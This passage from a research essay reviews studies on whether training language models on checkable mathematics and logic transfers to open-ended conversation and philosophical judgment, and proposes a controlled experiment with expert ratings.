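In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing transfer to questions without answer keys. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the source of the prompts and whether the reward came from an answer checker or a reward model.

The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved and the scores on two measures of open-ended conversation, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. For both, a judge model compares the trained model's responses with another model's, and the score is the share of comparisons the trained model wins.

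| Prompts and reward | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions in many subjects, checker | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions in many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable mathematics improved conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. More checkable questions didn't close the gap. A model that other researchers trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. In the other direction, the model trained on conversation solved about as many mathematics problems as the one trained on mathematics.

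Part of the improvement from 4.3 to 29.9 may be unrelated to reasoning, because a base model has had no training in answering requests and any reinforcement learning might teach it to give an orderly reply. The advantage of training on conversation is also hard to interpret, because a reward model and a judge model may give high scores to the same qualities. Yin and colleagues found that this advantage remained when they discounted length and formatting. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but ranked the three versions it compared in a similar order, and the pattern was the same when they repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model. These results address some of the concern, but neither judge was a human expert.

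If the pattern holds for philosophy, training directly on open-ended questions would help more than training on mathematics alone, though it would risk rewarding eloquence. The two kinds of training can also be combined. A model trained on mathematics with a checker and then on conversation with a reward model scored 83.2 on mathematics and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval.

### Training on objections and replies

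Some checkable tasks resemble philosophical argument more closely than school mathematics does. In defeasible reasoning, people draw conclusions that later information may overturn. For example, if a friend promises to come to dinner, it is reasonable to expect them. Learning that their train was cancelled undermines that expectation, and learning that they took a bus instead restores it. Philosophers weigh objections and replies in a similar way.

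*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) presents a training environment for this kind of reasoning. Each problem lists premises, rules, conflicts and preferences between arguments, and a program works out which claims survive. The twelve kinds of task include finding why a claim fails, predicting what changes when new information arrives, and overturning or rescuing a claim by adding something to a set of arguments. The program can check any addition the model invents by recalculating which claims survive.

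The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding completely correct answers but giving partial credit on four kinds of task. Its success rate on 1,440 new problems rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. On problems more complex than any used in training, it rose from 6.2 to 38.4 per cent. Most of the gain came from constructing arguments, where success rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent, while success at analysing arguments rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent.

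The researchers also ran 13 outside tests, five of which concern defeasible reasoning.

| Outside test | What the model has to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | Resolve contradictions using stated priorities | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| LogicNMR | Apply default rules and update conclusions | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| δ-NLI | Say whether new evidence strengthens or weakens an inference | 82.4 | 84.4 |
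| DEFREASING | Reason about inherited properties with exceptions | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Belief-R | Revise an earlier conclusion when new evidence requires it | 49.9 | 49.6 |

The first three gains are small but statistically significant, although part of the gain on δ-NLI came from more readable answers. The last two changes are not significant. On Belief-R, the model almost never revised a conclusion when it should have, before or after training. This failure matters for philosophy because the ability to construct objections is of little use to a philosopher who cannot give up a refuted premise. On one set of yes-or-no questions about defeasible reasoning, the model scored 2.0 points lower after training, with larger losses on questions about priorities and some kinds of exception.

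The model also gained 5.4 points on a science test and 5.3 on a programming test, but much of these gains came from finishing more answers within the length limit. Deveci and colleagues note that their results come from one small model, one training run and one reward design.

Their comparison of models is also relevant to Shulman's plan. Across 12 set-ups of existing models, rankings on ArgGYM's tasks correlated at 0.82 with rankings on δ-NLI and at −0.38 with rankings on DEFREASING. A developer who chose the best performer on ArgGYM would probably have chosen well for δ-NLI but poorly for DEFREASING, even though both test defeasible reasoning.

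An ArgGYM problem also includes the judgment that philosophers argue about. If its rules give the dominance argument priority over the expected-value argument, the program can work out that two-boxing survives, but the real dispute is about whether the dominance argument should have that priority.

### Formal logic and ordinary meaning

Training on formal subjects might also teach a model to prefer formal answers where they are out of place. Ross's paradox is a standard example. In the usual logic of obligation, "You are obliged to tell the truth" implies "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", but most people would reject that inference.

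*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 200 inferences of ten kinds. In six of the kinds, formal logic and everyday judgment conflict. Two pairs of models each shared a base model, and only one model in each pair was trained to reason at length. The table shows how often each model agreed with everyday judgment on those six kinds.

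| Model | No guidance on which standard to use | Told to use everyday interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, ordinary | 46.1% | 64.2% |
| Olmo, reasoning | 30.6% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3, ordinary | 59.2% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 27.5% | 75.6% |

Without guidance, the reasoning versions followed formal logic much more often than the ordinary versions. With guidance, they did about as well as the ordinary versions, so most of the difference seems to lie in disposition rather than capability. But guidance worked less well on the two other reasoning models, which agreed with everyday judgment only about half the time even when told to. The models gave inconsistent results when asked to decide for themselves which standard was appropriate, a choice philosophers have to make all the time.

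Following formal logic isn't a mistake in itself. A philosopher discussing Ross's paradox should know that the inference is valid in standard deontic logic but sounds wrong, and should ask whether the logic needs changing. Ozeki and colleagues based the everyday answers on the literature on logic and language rather than surveying ordinary speakers. The paired models may also differ in other parts of their training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on mathematics.

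The same data bear on intellectual honesty. Models could answer "undetermined", and the ordinary Olmo model avoided taking a side on 20 per cent of the conflicting inferences, compared with 3 per cent for the reasoning version. For Qwen3 the figures were about 9 per cent and less than 1 per cent. The researchers never counted "undetermined" as the right answer, so these results don't prove overconfidence, but they do suggest that training a model to reason at length doesn't automatically make it more willing to leave a contested question open. Damani and colleagues found that training for calibration improved calibration in other subjects, but those subjects all had answer keys.

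### Does thinking longer help a model judge philosophy?

The most direct evidence on philosophical arguments comes from Cooper and colleagues, who compared ten pairs of models with and without "thinking", the long private reasoning that developers train mainly on checkable problems. Each model rated the critiques in their dataset. The table shows each model's ranking error, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.173.

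| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

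Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The average reduction was about 0.001, while the margin of error on a single score was about 0.02. This surprised Cooper and colleagues, who believe that longer reasoning can improve a model's ratings. Their best guess is that developers train thinking on mathematics and programming, and that this training does not generalise to conceptual questions.

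The comparison doesn't establish that explanation. In the first six pairs, thinking is a setting that users can switch on or off, so both versions had the same training. If mathematics training had improved the model's judgment in general, both would have benefited and the table would not show it. Only the last four pairs compare separately trained versions, and their results are mixed too. The versions without thinking also wrote out an analysis before giving their scores, which may have been enough reasoning for a short critique.

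The overall ranking of models is no clearer. GPT-5 and two versions of o3, all trained to reason at length, were among the four best judges. But o1, an earlier reasoning model, did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from about the same time. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have continued to improve at rating critiques. But their developers changed many things at once, so the improvement could have come from better pretraining or from more training on human judgments.

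Legal philosophy could provide another test. Judges who work from the same statutes and precedents may reach different decisions because they disagree about what law is and where it comes from. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with one task for understanding these views and another for applying them in legal reasoning. This separation would help in a study of transfer, because a model can learn to describe a theory of law from its training data without being able to reason with it.

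### A decisive experiment

None of these studies asked experts to compare philosophical writing by otherwise identical models trained on different subjects. Yin and colleagues' design could be adapted to do so. Researchers would start with one base model and give every copy the same brief training in answering requests, so that mathematics training would get no credit for teaching this. They would then train the copies with equal amounts of computing power:

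| Version | Training questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | None |
| Checkable | Mathematics, logic and defeasible reasoning | Answer checker |
| Conversation | Open-ended requests | Reward model |
| Conceptual | Philosophical questions | Judge model with a rubric |

Cheng and colleagues found that the same training moved two models in opposite directions, so the researchers would need at least two base models. They would also need several runs of each version, since one lucky run could look like transfer. Two base models, with three trained versions of each and three runs per version, would require 18 runs. Yin and colleagues needed 20 to 27 GPU-hours per run, so the total would be under 500 GPU-hours for models of the size they used.

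Expert time would probably cost more. Each version would write critiques and short essays on the same unfamiliar questions, and philosophers would compare them in pairs without knowing which version wrote each one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that experts prefer one version 60 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 200 pairs. At ten minutes per critique, one comparison would take around 65 hours, and essays would take longer. Comparing three trained versions with the control on two base models would take nearly 400 hours for the critiques alone.

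Hiding the source of each text is difficult because training changes style as well as reasoning. A fixed length limit would help, as would having one model rewrite all the texts in the same style. The researchers could have experts rate a sample before and after rewriting to see how much the rewriting changes their preferences.

An easier first step would be to have every version rate the critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which already includes expert ratings. The base models would have to predate the dataset's July 2026 release so that they couldn't have learned the ratings.

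The researchers should also test separately for each of the three things that might carry over. Altered versions of Newcomb's problem would test whether a model follows the logic when the predictor's accuracy changes. Mixing questions with known answers among the conceptual ones would test its calibration. To test general habits, experts could point out a real flaw in each model's essay and rate the revision. This test is needed because ArgGYM's training made the model better at constructing arguments but no more willing to revise its beliefs. If the checkable version beat the control only on the altered puzzles, the developer would have a reason to use mathematics and logic to train logical skills and to look for a different training signal to improve calibration and general habits.
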